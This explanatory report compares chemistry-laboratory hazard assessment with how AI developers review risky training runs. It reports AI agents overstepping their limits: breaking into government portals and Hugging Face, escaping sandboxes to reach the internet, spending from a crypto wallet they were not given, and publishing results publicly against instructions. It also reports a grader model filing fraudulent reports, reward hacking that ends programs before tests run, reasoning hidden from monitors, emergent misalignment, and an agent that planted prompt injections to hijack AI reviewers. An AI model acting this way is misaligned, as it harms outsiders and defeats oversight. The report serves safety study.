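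The true ratio could be higher or lower than 11. At Backus's own university, laboratories had a much lower injury rate than the university as a whole. Robin Izzo of Princeton wrote that several universities had compared their rates with those of companies known for safety and found no significant difference. But Banholzer objected that most universities leave students out of their injury figures, and students do much of the laboratory work. *Laboratory Injury Rate Reference* (Tung, 2015) quotes a message in which Dennis Nolan of the University of Texas at Austin explained that US labour statistics don't separate laboratories from the rest of a university or a chemical company.

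Even a reliable ratio would be weak evidence about the effect of hazard assessment. Companies also have more permanent staff, tighter supervision and more repeated work, and any of these could explain a lower accident rate.

### How large a study would have to be

A direct test would count accidents among researchers who formally assess their experiments and among those who don't, but this is difficult because serious accidents are rare. Suppose they happen once per 1,000 researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one person working for one year, and that assessment halves this rate. The starting rate is an assumption because nobody has measured the real one.

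The number of researcher-years needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

Here a is the accident rate without assessment (0.001) and b is the rate with it (0.0005). The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if assessment has no effect, and 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the halving if it is real. The study would need about 47,000 researcher-years in each group, with about 47 serious accidents expected without assessment and 24 with it.

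Ménard and Trant estimated that the United States has around 10,000 academic research groups in chemistry. If each has ten members, a one-year study would have to include nearly every group. In Canada, which has about 880 groups, the same study would take more than ten years. The required sample would actually be larger, because people in one laboratory share equipment and habits, so their accidents are not independent.

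The required size depends heavily on which accidents the study counts. Hwang, in *Last Year, Laboratory Accidents Increased... Three Serious Accidents Reported*, reports 232 accidents among about 1.32 million research personnel in Korea in 2019, including three that the government classed as serious. The table applies the same formula to those rates and to two assumed ones.

| What the study counts | Rate per 1,000 researcher-years | Researcher-years needed in each group |
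|---|---|---|
| Any minor injury (assumed rate) | 100 | About 470 |
| Serious accidents (assumed rate) | 1 | About 47,000 |
| Korean accidents needing at least three days' treatment | 0.18 | About 270,000 |
| Korean accidents classed as serious | 0.002 | About 21 million |

Two-thirds of the Korean personnel were undergraduates, many of whom probably spend only a few hours a week in a laboratory. The accident rate is likely to be higher among full-time researchers, so a study of them would need fewer participants.

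A study that counts minor injuries is easier to do, but minor injuries may be a poor guide to serious ones. A new rule about gloves could prevent many small cuts without making an explosion any less likely. Near misses are also more common than serious accidents, but a laboratory that starts to take them seriously will probably report more of them.

Serious accidents are also too rare for a laboratory to judge its assessments by its own accident record. At the assumed rate, a group of ten people has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a serious accident. If assessment halved the rate, the chance would be 95 percent, so a clean record is almost no evidence of whether assessment works.

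A smaller study could match each laboratory that had an accident with a similar one that did not, and check which of them had properly assessed the work. If half of the comparison laboratories had a good assessment, and a good assessment halved the odds of an accident, about 135 laboratories in each group would be enough. Korea records more accidents than that every year and requires a written analysis, so it already has much of the material. Reviewers would have to judge the assessments without knowing which laboratories had accidents, because a gap in an assessment looks more obvious after an accident. The result would still not prove that assessment prevents accidents, since careful groups may write better assessments and also have fewer accidents for other reasons.

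### Evidence from students and other workplaces

There is no direct test, so the best available evidence comes from related measures. Reniers, Ponnet and Kempeneers (2014) ran an experiment on safety sessions for chemistry students. In their model, knowledge affects how people perceive danger, perception affects attitude, attitude affects behaviour, and behaviour determines the consequences. Ménard and Trant report that the students' self-reported knowledge, perception and attitude improved, but their behaviour did not. The sessions were training rather than hazard assessment, but the result suggests that people who understand a hazard may still not act on it.

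Stark et al. (2023) had a more encouraging result using a physical measure, the amount students spilled during an experiment. Giving students safety information about the experiment beforehand cut spillage by a median of 50 percent, with an uncertainty range from no reduction to 71 percent. Repeating the experiment cut spillage by 61 percent, with a range of 52 to 72 percent. Practice may therefore help at least as much as information, which supports doing a dry run first.

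Supervision may matter too. According to Bechtold (2018), Schroeder said that students with an actively engaged PI reported fewer accidents. This could mean that engaged PIs prevent accidents or choose safer projects.

Larger studies come from ordinary workplaces. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies, published up to July 2015, of 120 safety measures. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when workers didn't have to decide whether to use them. Measures aimed at a whole group or organisation worked better than those aimed at individuals. Safety training was ineffective without other efforts. Laws and enforcement had smaller effects but reach many more people.

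The review had no category for hazard assessment, so these results support it only indirectly. They suggest that an assessment is more likely to prevent injuries if it leads a team to remove a hazard or install equipment than if it only reminds people to take care. The air measurements behind control banding fit this pattern, since equipment kept particles away from workers.

Most research on workplace safety does not measure injuries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) examined 53 reviews published since 2015. Of 90 evaluations of training intended to improve safety performance, only three measured accident or injury rates. The others measured outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes and reported behaviour, which can improve separately, as the students in the Reniers experiment show.

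### The surgical checklist

Surgery has far better data for comparison, because hospitals perform thousands of operations and record deaths and complications. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied a World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams stopped at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the planned operation and the instrument count. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent.

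The study compared each hospital with its own past, so other changes at the same time could have contributed to the result. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues published a much larger before-and-after study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, with more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, differences small enough to be due to chance.

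The two results may both be right. Ontario's hospitals started with fewer complications, so they had less room to improve. The first eight hospitals had volunteered and had help introducing the checklist, while Ontario's were responding to a province-wide policy, and some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. In a trial at two Norwegian hospitals, surgical departments adopted the checklist in random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. This is evidence that the checklist can help, but its benefit seems to depend on how people use it.

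Surgical checklists cover familiar tasks, so their results can't be applied directly to an experiment nobody has run. But hazard assessments, like checklists, can become empty paperwork. A laboratory can watch for this without waiting for accident data by recording what each assessment changed in the plan, such as a smaller batch, a different solvent or a new shield. If 30 assessments in a row changed nothing, the group may be doing very safe work, but someone from outside should check whether it is only filling in forms.

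## How AI developers review risky experiments

AI developers also run experiments that nobody has run before, and since 2023 some have written rules for deciding when such work is too dangerous to continue. Most of the evidence on how the rules work comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published detailed accounts in 2026 after its unreleased models broke into other organisations' computers.

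### What can go wrong before release

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. In a training run, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does better at some task. A fine-tune is a shorter run that changes what an existing model does, for example by training it on legal documents. Researchers can also turn a model into an agent, without changing its weights, by giving it a goal and tools such as a web browser or the ability to run code. Any of these experiments is exploratory if nobody knows beforehand what the model will be able to do.

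A model can hurt people during training, before a company releases it. It was fair to assume otherwise when training mostly meant predicting the next word in a stored text. In reinforcement learning, however, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the tasks involve tools, the model takes real actions throughout training.

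An agent in training can get into someone else's computers, leak private data, or leak its own weights, which a thief could run without the company's safeguards. The experiment may also give the model a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. That ability is a hazard even while nobody is using the model, because someone could steal the model or connect it to the wrong tools.

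OpenAI controls its research more tightly than its products for three reasons, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures. First, models in development have not finished their safety training. Second, researchers use them in larger setups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents used in one attempt at a famous problem in fluid mathematics. Third, training involves too many actions for people to check each one.

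### The cases OpenAI has published

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then set up a public page listing cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports 19 cases by mid-October. The earliest was from January, and most were from May or June. The table lists the Hugging Face break-in and five other incidents, all of which arose in training or testing.

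| Date in 2026 | Type of work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June | Research task with an automated grader | An agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission |
| 19 June | Training or evaluation | An agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal |
| 26 June | Testing | An agent paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it |
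| July | Cybersecurity evaluation | A research model broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research systems |
| 20 September | Training | An agent gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot |
| 6 October | Evaluation | A model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings |

The Medicare agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then took both public and non-public data from the portal. It also read parts of the portal's program files and created a small file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and confirmed that its models had accessed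 government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. It named four agencies (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the message. An incident plan written before the experiment could have specified whom to call and how soon.

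Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases, because OpenAI could publish only the cases it had found. The size of its review still shows why rare failures matter in this kind of work. If one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce about ten break-ins.

In the hospital case, the automated grader did not consistently flag the agent's behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks scoring errors like this may explain the Hugging Face incident, since earlier training may have rewarded cheating that the graders did not detect. If he is right, reviewers need to examine the scoring as carefully as the security, because a harmful experiment can also train the model to do more harm.

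### The pauses of August and September 2026

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the company's rules on severe risks, has two capability thresholds. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

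On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, much as a cautious laboratory contains a powder before testing its toxicity.

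Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company was also holding back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

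The second pause followed the internet access on 20 September. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It used the time to investigate and add blocks in two independent layers.

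That response looks slow by OpenAI's own standard. In August, the company had said that staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule covers likely breaches of a critical security boundary, which would seem to include unauthorised internet access. Part of the delay may have been technical, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed.

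OpenAI now has a central system for stopping research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. Output also stops if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, so stopping output faster saves very little time if staff spend two hours discussing an ambiguous alert. They also need a rule on who may use the system and when.

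### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides work with a model into three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and the safeguards around it.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
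| Staff use | The internet, company messages, source code and internal systems | Training the model to behave as intended, software that blocks dangerous actions, and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' tasks and systems | The same training and blocking software, with investigations of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think training alone can yet make a model safe. It separates the work from the internet with three layers of protection and uses its strongest models to look for gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models escaped hardened virtual machines (software versions of separate computers), found new routes to the internet, and found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that an experiment described as offline is isolated,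 and someone has to keep testing that it is.

Monitoring is the second line of defence. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work being monitored. Before then, the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run that used tools.

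Risk rises sharply when OpenAI's staff start using a model, because the model is no longer isolated and gains access to the systems OpenAI runs on. Before then, the company tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past programming work. Researchers can simulate the internet for an isolated model, but they can't be sure the model will behave the same way on the real internet.

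OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of what testing can miss. Staff had limited access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace, but it published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but this could not make the information private again because other people had already read it. They used the method in their own entries to a public competition.

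OpenAI paused staff access after this and other failures. It turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that considers a whole session, since a series of steps can cause harm even if each one looks acceptable. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. The low rating is hard to justify if only luck prevented the damage.

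### Safety cases and who approves them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. On 28 September 2026, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

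OpenAI, which does not claim to have full safety cases yet, calls them an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour can appear each time models become more capable. An aircraft engineer can base a safety argument on the known properties of materials, but an AI developer has no comparable theory to predict what a larger training run will produce. An honest document for such a run would have to state which behaviour the developer can't predict and what would limit the damage.

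OpenAI keeps approval inside the company. Under its April 2025 framework, a group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. The group's members understand the technology and can see confidential work, but the leaders who make the decision also want the model to go ahead. A university's biosafety committee, by contrast, includes outsiders and can block some experiments.

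Outsiders test OpenAI's most capable models before release, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the Hugging Face incident. Both kinds of review come after much of the risky training is over.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had the clearest rule about training. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause a training run if the model's abilities called for stronger security than the company had. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy and no longer promised to stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind, relying more on published risk reports and a list of safety goals. The company argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. That argument is reasonable for the industry as a whole, but the change removed a stopping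 point that Anthropic had set in advance.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm. The company tests models for signs that they are approaching these levels. Once a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires this review before large-scale internal use. The main approval points therefore come after a model has learned the dangerous ability.

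Tests by developers other than OpenAI have also affected outsiders. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed security incidents that summer. A model that Meta was still developing got onto the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had made a setup error. A developer's review therefore has to cover its contractors' equipment as well as its own.

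### What the law requires before release

California and the European Union both have rules that apply to some work before release, but neither requires a regulator to approve an experiment. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match these rules. That framework depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while the company's separate Preparedness Framework does not. The difference matters because a fine-tune or a new set of tools can make a model more dangerous with very little extra computing.

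The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Some duties for the largest general-purpose models begin earlier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold, normally 10²⁵ computing operations, which can happen before training ends. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to assess severe risks throughout development, with lighter tests at set points. A model that a company never intends to sell, like the main one in the Hugging Face incident, could still fall outside these duties.

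California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks.

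The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report certain other incidents within 15 days, but most of the categories involve death or injury. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the Medicare one, which hurt nobody, would probably not have to be reported unless it fell into that category.

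New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows the Californian law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It was due to take effect in January 2027. The incidents of 2026 have prompted new proposals. US lawmakers are working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

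Universities have instead tried reviewing projects before funding them. US ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, but under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its results. In 2020, Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review to fill that gap for projects seeking money from its AI institute. Applicants described how their research could harm society and how they would reduce the harm. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statements, asked some applicants for changes, and had to finish its review before the institute released the money.

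Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford published results from the first year in 2021. The panel had reviewed 41 proposals, and its most common concerns included harm to minority groups, misuse of the results and unrepresentative data. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could be from 37 to 77 percent. The figure is also based on the researchers' own opinions, and the study did not measure whether the projects caused less harm.

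Stanford's AI institute kept the review requirement in later rounds of grants. In 2020, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, began asking authors how their work affects society, but its reviewers see a paper only after the experiment is over. Stanford's review comes early enough to change the plan, and the panel can withhold money until the plan is changed. But this only works for researchers who need the grant, and a student who fine-tunes a freely available model on a computer the laboratory already owns doesn't have to apply for one.

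## Whether laboratory methods suit exploratory machine learning

A student who fine-tunes a freely available model on the laboratory's own computer has to judge the hazards much as a chemist does with a new compound. The chemist's methods for finding hazards and handling changes work fairly well here, but limits on quantity transfer badly because anyone who has the file can copy a trained model. Good test results are also weaker evidence of safety than they are in chemistry, since some models behave differently when they are being monitored.

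### Finding hazards with STPA and related methods

Recent studies have mostly used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for danger in the way people and machines direct one another, even when no part has broken. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a company that uses an agent it doesn't trust to write code and run experiments. The analysis focused on the agent sending the company's secret code to outsiders, and had four stages:

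1. List the losses to avoid and the dangerous situations that could lead to them. Mylius listed six losses and 18 situations.
2. Draw who instructs whom and what information comes back, including the developers, the agent, the monitoring software and a human auditor.
3. For each instruction, ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each of these failures might occur.

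For the instruction "shut down the agent", Mylius identified in the third stage the possibility that staff would act too late. A possible reason, identified in the fourth stage, was that managers want the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. Mylius also found that a memory reset might fail without anyone checking, that the agent might persuade the auditor to approve bad code, and that it might store notes in ordinary files to get around the resets.

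The question about late shutdowns proved relevant a year later, when OpenAI took two and a half hours to halt a run after its monitoring software had detected a problem. But Mylius did not compare STPA with another method, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same factors. An earlier safety argument for the same set-up had left out some of these factors, but it was not meant to be complete.

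Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct a typical AI company and studied a coding agent inside it. They combined STPA with two related methods. With the first, they checked published rules for missing responsibilities and found that the rules specified who could expand a model's use but not who could restrict it or pause work. With the second, they examined how ordinary variation can add up to a failure even when everyone does a reasonable job. This analysis suggested that reviewers may be less independent than they seem, because they read the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code itself.

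Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to show whether these possible weaknesses occur. They expect other analysts to produce different lists, as the two clinic teams did. They declined to rank the hazards because any estimate of likelihood would have looked more precise than it was.

Some researchers set aside HazOp because it assumes a clear design and no adversary, and failure mode and effects analysis because it concentrates on single components. Others still see uses for both. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes them in a catalogue of strategies for systems built on language models. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts failure analysis to AI by listing each failure's causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. Its examples range from mislabelled training data to staff who don't know whom to tell about a problem.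 A team can turn the listed signals into stop points for an exploratory run.

HazOp's guide words can also help with the parts of a run that have a clear design. For the reward, "as well as" prompts the team to ask what besides doing the task would earn points. For monitoring, "no" prompts them to ask whether the run continues when the monitor crashes. A small team can ask these questions in minutes without learning STPA.

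### Emergent misalignment

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), partly automated with language models, can help developers anticipate many problems that seem unforeseeable. Emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task, is a hard test of that claim. Its discoverers found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

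In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. A version trained on secure code did not do this. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the best-known rate of harmful answers, 20 percent, came from eight questions that the researchers chose after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

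Reviewers of the plan would probably have asked whether someone could use the model to plant security holes, but they would have had little reason to ask how it would complete a sentence about being betrayed. When Schreiber and Goldstein asked this, the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

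Their test had 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another AI model scored the results from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the scores of models trained on insecure code with those of models trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models showed it in both training runs.

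Other training data produce the effect more readily. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data on 168 unrelated prompts, each repeated eight times. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues also found the effect after reinforcement learning.

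Li and colleagues argue that the effect is predictable. Before training, they measured how closely a model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts resembled its activity on the planned training data. After training, the prompts closest to the data tended to get the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that internal activity before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

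These methods could help a reviewer choose test questions, but the correlation predicts which prompts will get the worst answers, not whether a new dataset will make the model harmful. It also averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it is less informative about any single prompt. Someone had to suspect the hazard before they could look for it, and as with the mousepox experiment, the right question is easier to write after the result is known.

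A team can protect itself without guessing which question will reveal a problem. It can give the model a fixed set of varied questions before and after every fine-tune, and compare the result with a similar fine-tune on harmless data. Schreiber and Goldstein's version needs only 720 short answers per model, which software can collect and score. This test would not catch everything, because a general set of questions may not include the contexts in which harmful answers appear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three common remedies made harmful answers rarer but did not prevent them in particular contexts, some of them entirely harmless.

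### Whether small models predict large ones

Developers can predict some properties of a large model from small ones. A model's average error in predicting text usually falls smoothly as developers add computing power, and in 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller training runs. But a low prediction error doesn't show whether a model is safe, and emergent misalignment has not followed such a smooth curve.

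The table gives Schreiber and Goldstein's results for the five open models that showed the effect at least once. Each figure is the gap in points between the versions trained on secure and insecure code, so a larger figure is worse. The two runs differed only in the random numbers used in training.

| Model | Size (billions of weights) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
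| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.3 (may be chance) | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 1.0 (may be chance) | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.3 (may be chance) | 1.0 |

The other seven models, with 4 to 120 billion weights, showed no clear effect. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67. A team that tried the insecure code on a model with 8 billion weights would have seen nothing wrong, and might have gone on to one with 671 billion. A team that ran the 70-billion model only once might also have judged it safe.

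Probably no model size is small enough to make every fine-tune safe, because the threshold depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the same test, although larger models were worse. Li and colleagues also worked with models of only 14 to 32 billion weights.

It is therefore safer to start with the intended model and train it for less time. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the model during training, which lasted about 40 steps, and looked for the last copy without statistically clear misalignment. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, this copy came between steps 8 and 36. It had learned at least 90 percent of the task in five of those runs, and 75 and 87 percent in the other two.

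These intermediate copies are good places for stop points, but a gap too small to detect does not prove safety. The method also failed for the medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and the team could not avoid it while keeping 90 percent of the task performance. The advice was itself harmful, so learning to give it was almost the same as becoming misaligned. OpenAI does not provide intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers made each training step much smaller instead. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

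New generations of models can also change faster than testers expect. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than anticipated. One concerns how much a model can work out without writing down its steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the hardest mathematics problems that earlier models solved without written steps would take a strong student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. A team that expected the earlier trend to continue would have relied too much on reading the model's written reasoning.

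### Safety levels for models and for runs

In 2023, Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels for its AI Safety Levels. Level 1 was for models with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, level 2 for most chatbots of the time, and level 3 for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Each level required its own security and safeguards against misuse. In May 2025, the company applied level 3 protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed it. A cautious control banding tool similarly assigns stricter controls when data are missing.

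A biologist chooses containment before opening the sample, but a level based on tests of a trained model, as in Google DeepMind's framework, may come too late to protect anyone during the training run. The levels also rate the model more than the activity, an approach that the World Health Organization tried to change in biology. The same model is much less dangerous in a sealed test environment than with a web browser and someone's password.

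In 2026, Anthropic released one model as Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. The weights pose the same hazard in both releases, but the controls depend on who uses the model and for what.

A research group could band its runs in the same way, by combining what the model can do with what it can reach. Reach is similar to exposure in control banding, because the team can check it before the first run. This grid is an invented example that nobody has tested:

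| Model's abilities | Produces text only | Runs code in a sandbox | Reaches the internet or real accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests found nothing dangerous | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 |
| Untested, or known to be dangerous | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 3 |

In band 1, software checks the run's settings and tests the finished model. Band 2 also requires someone outside the team to approve the run and a person to read some of the transcripts. Band 3 requires a panel's approval, live monitoring and someone on duty who can stop the run. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. If nobody has tested the sandbox's isolation, the run belongs in the right-hand column.

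### Which changes need a new review

In a laboratory, management of change begins with a list of changes likely to matter. Machine learning needs a different list, because some edits that look cosmetic have large effects. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few harmless examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but that much of the apparent correction came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

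Changes to the reward deserve a review even if the task stays the same. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward and enough training pressure can teach an otherwise well-behaved model to cheat. The cheating can be simple. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. A model could score by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising a test and printing the expected answer. The researchers first trained the models on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as compatible with good behaviour, hoping to prevent broader misalignment, but this did not work. Closing the loopholes, as they did in their comparison runs, is probably better.

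A group might sort changes like this:

| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| New random numbers for the same run | Proceed, but repeat all the tests |
| Different format or length of training examples | Repeat the tests on a short run before a full one |
| Training data on a new subject or from a new source | Review |
| New reward, grader or test cases | Review, and look for ways to score without doing the task |
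| New tool, account or network connection | Review, and choose the band again |
| New starting model | Review, and reset the monitoring thresholds |

The last row comes from Carlucci and colleagues, who warn that alert thresholds set for an old model may not suit its replacement. They also describe a drift that no single request would reveal, in which staff grant exceptions to the permissions, delete alerts that have never detected a problem, and review more code in the same time. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every control at once. A group can check for this drift by counting its permission exceptions every month and noting how old they are.

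### Where a training run differs from a laboratory experiment

There are far more machine learning runs than chemistry experiments, and agents launch some of the runs. When Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these because there were too many for people to read. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. In all four, the instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the model to the real internet.

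Mistakes in experiments with AI agents mostly endanger outsiders. A chemist who skips a precaution may lose a hand, which is a strong reason to take care, but AI researchers can be safe while their agent attacks a stranger. In one of AISI's security tests, an agent based on Mythos 5 mistook real software developers for part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It hid instructions in a code submission to hijack any AI assistant that reviewed it. The developers could not take precautions for the experiment, as a chemist can, because they did not know it was under way.

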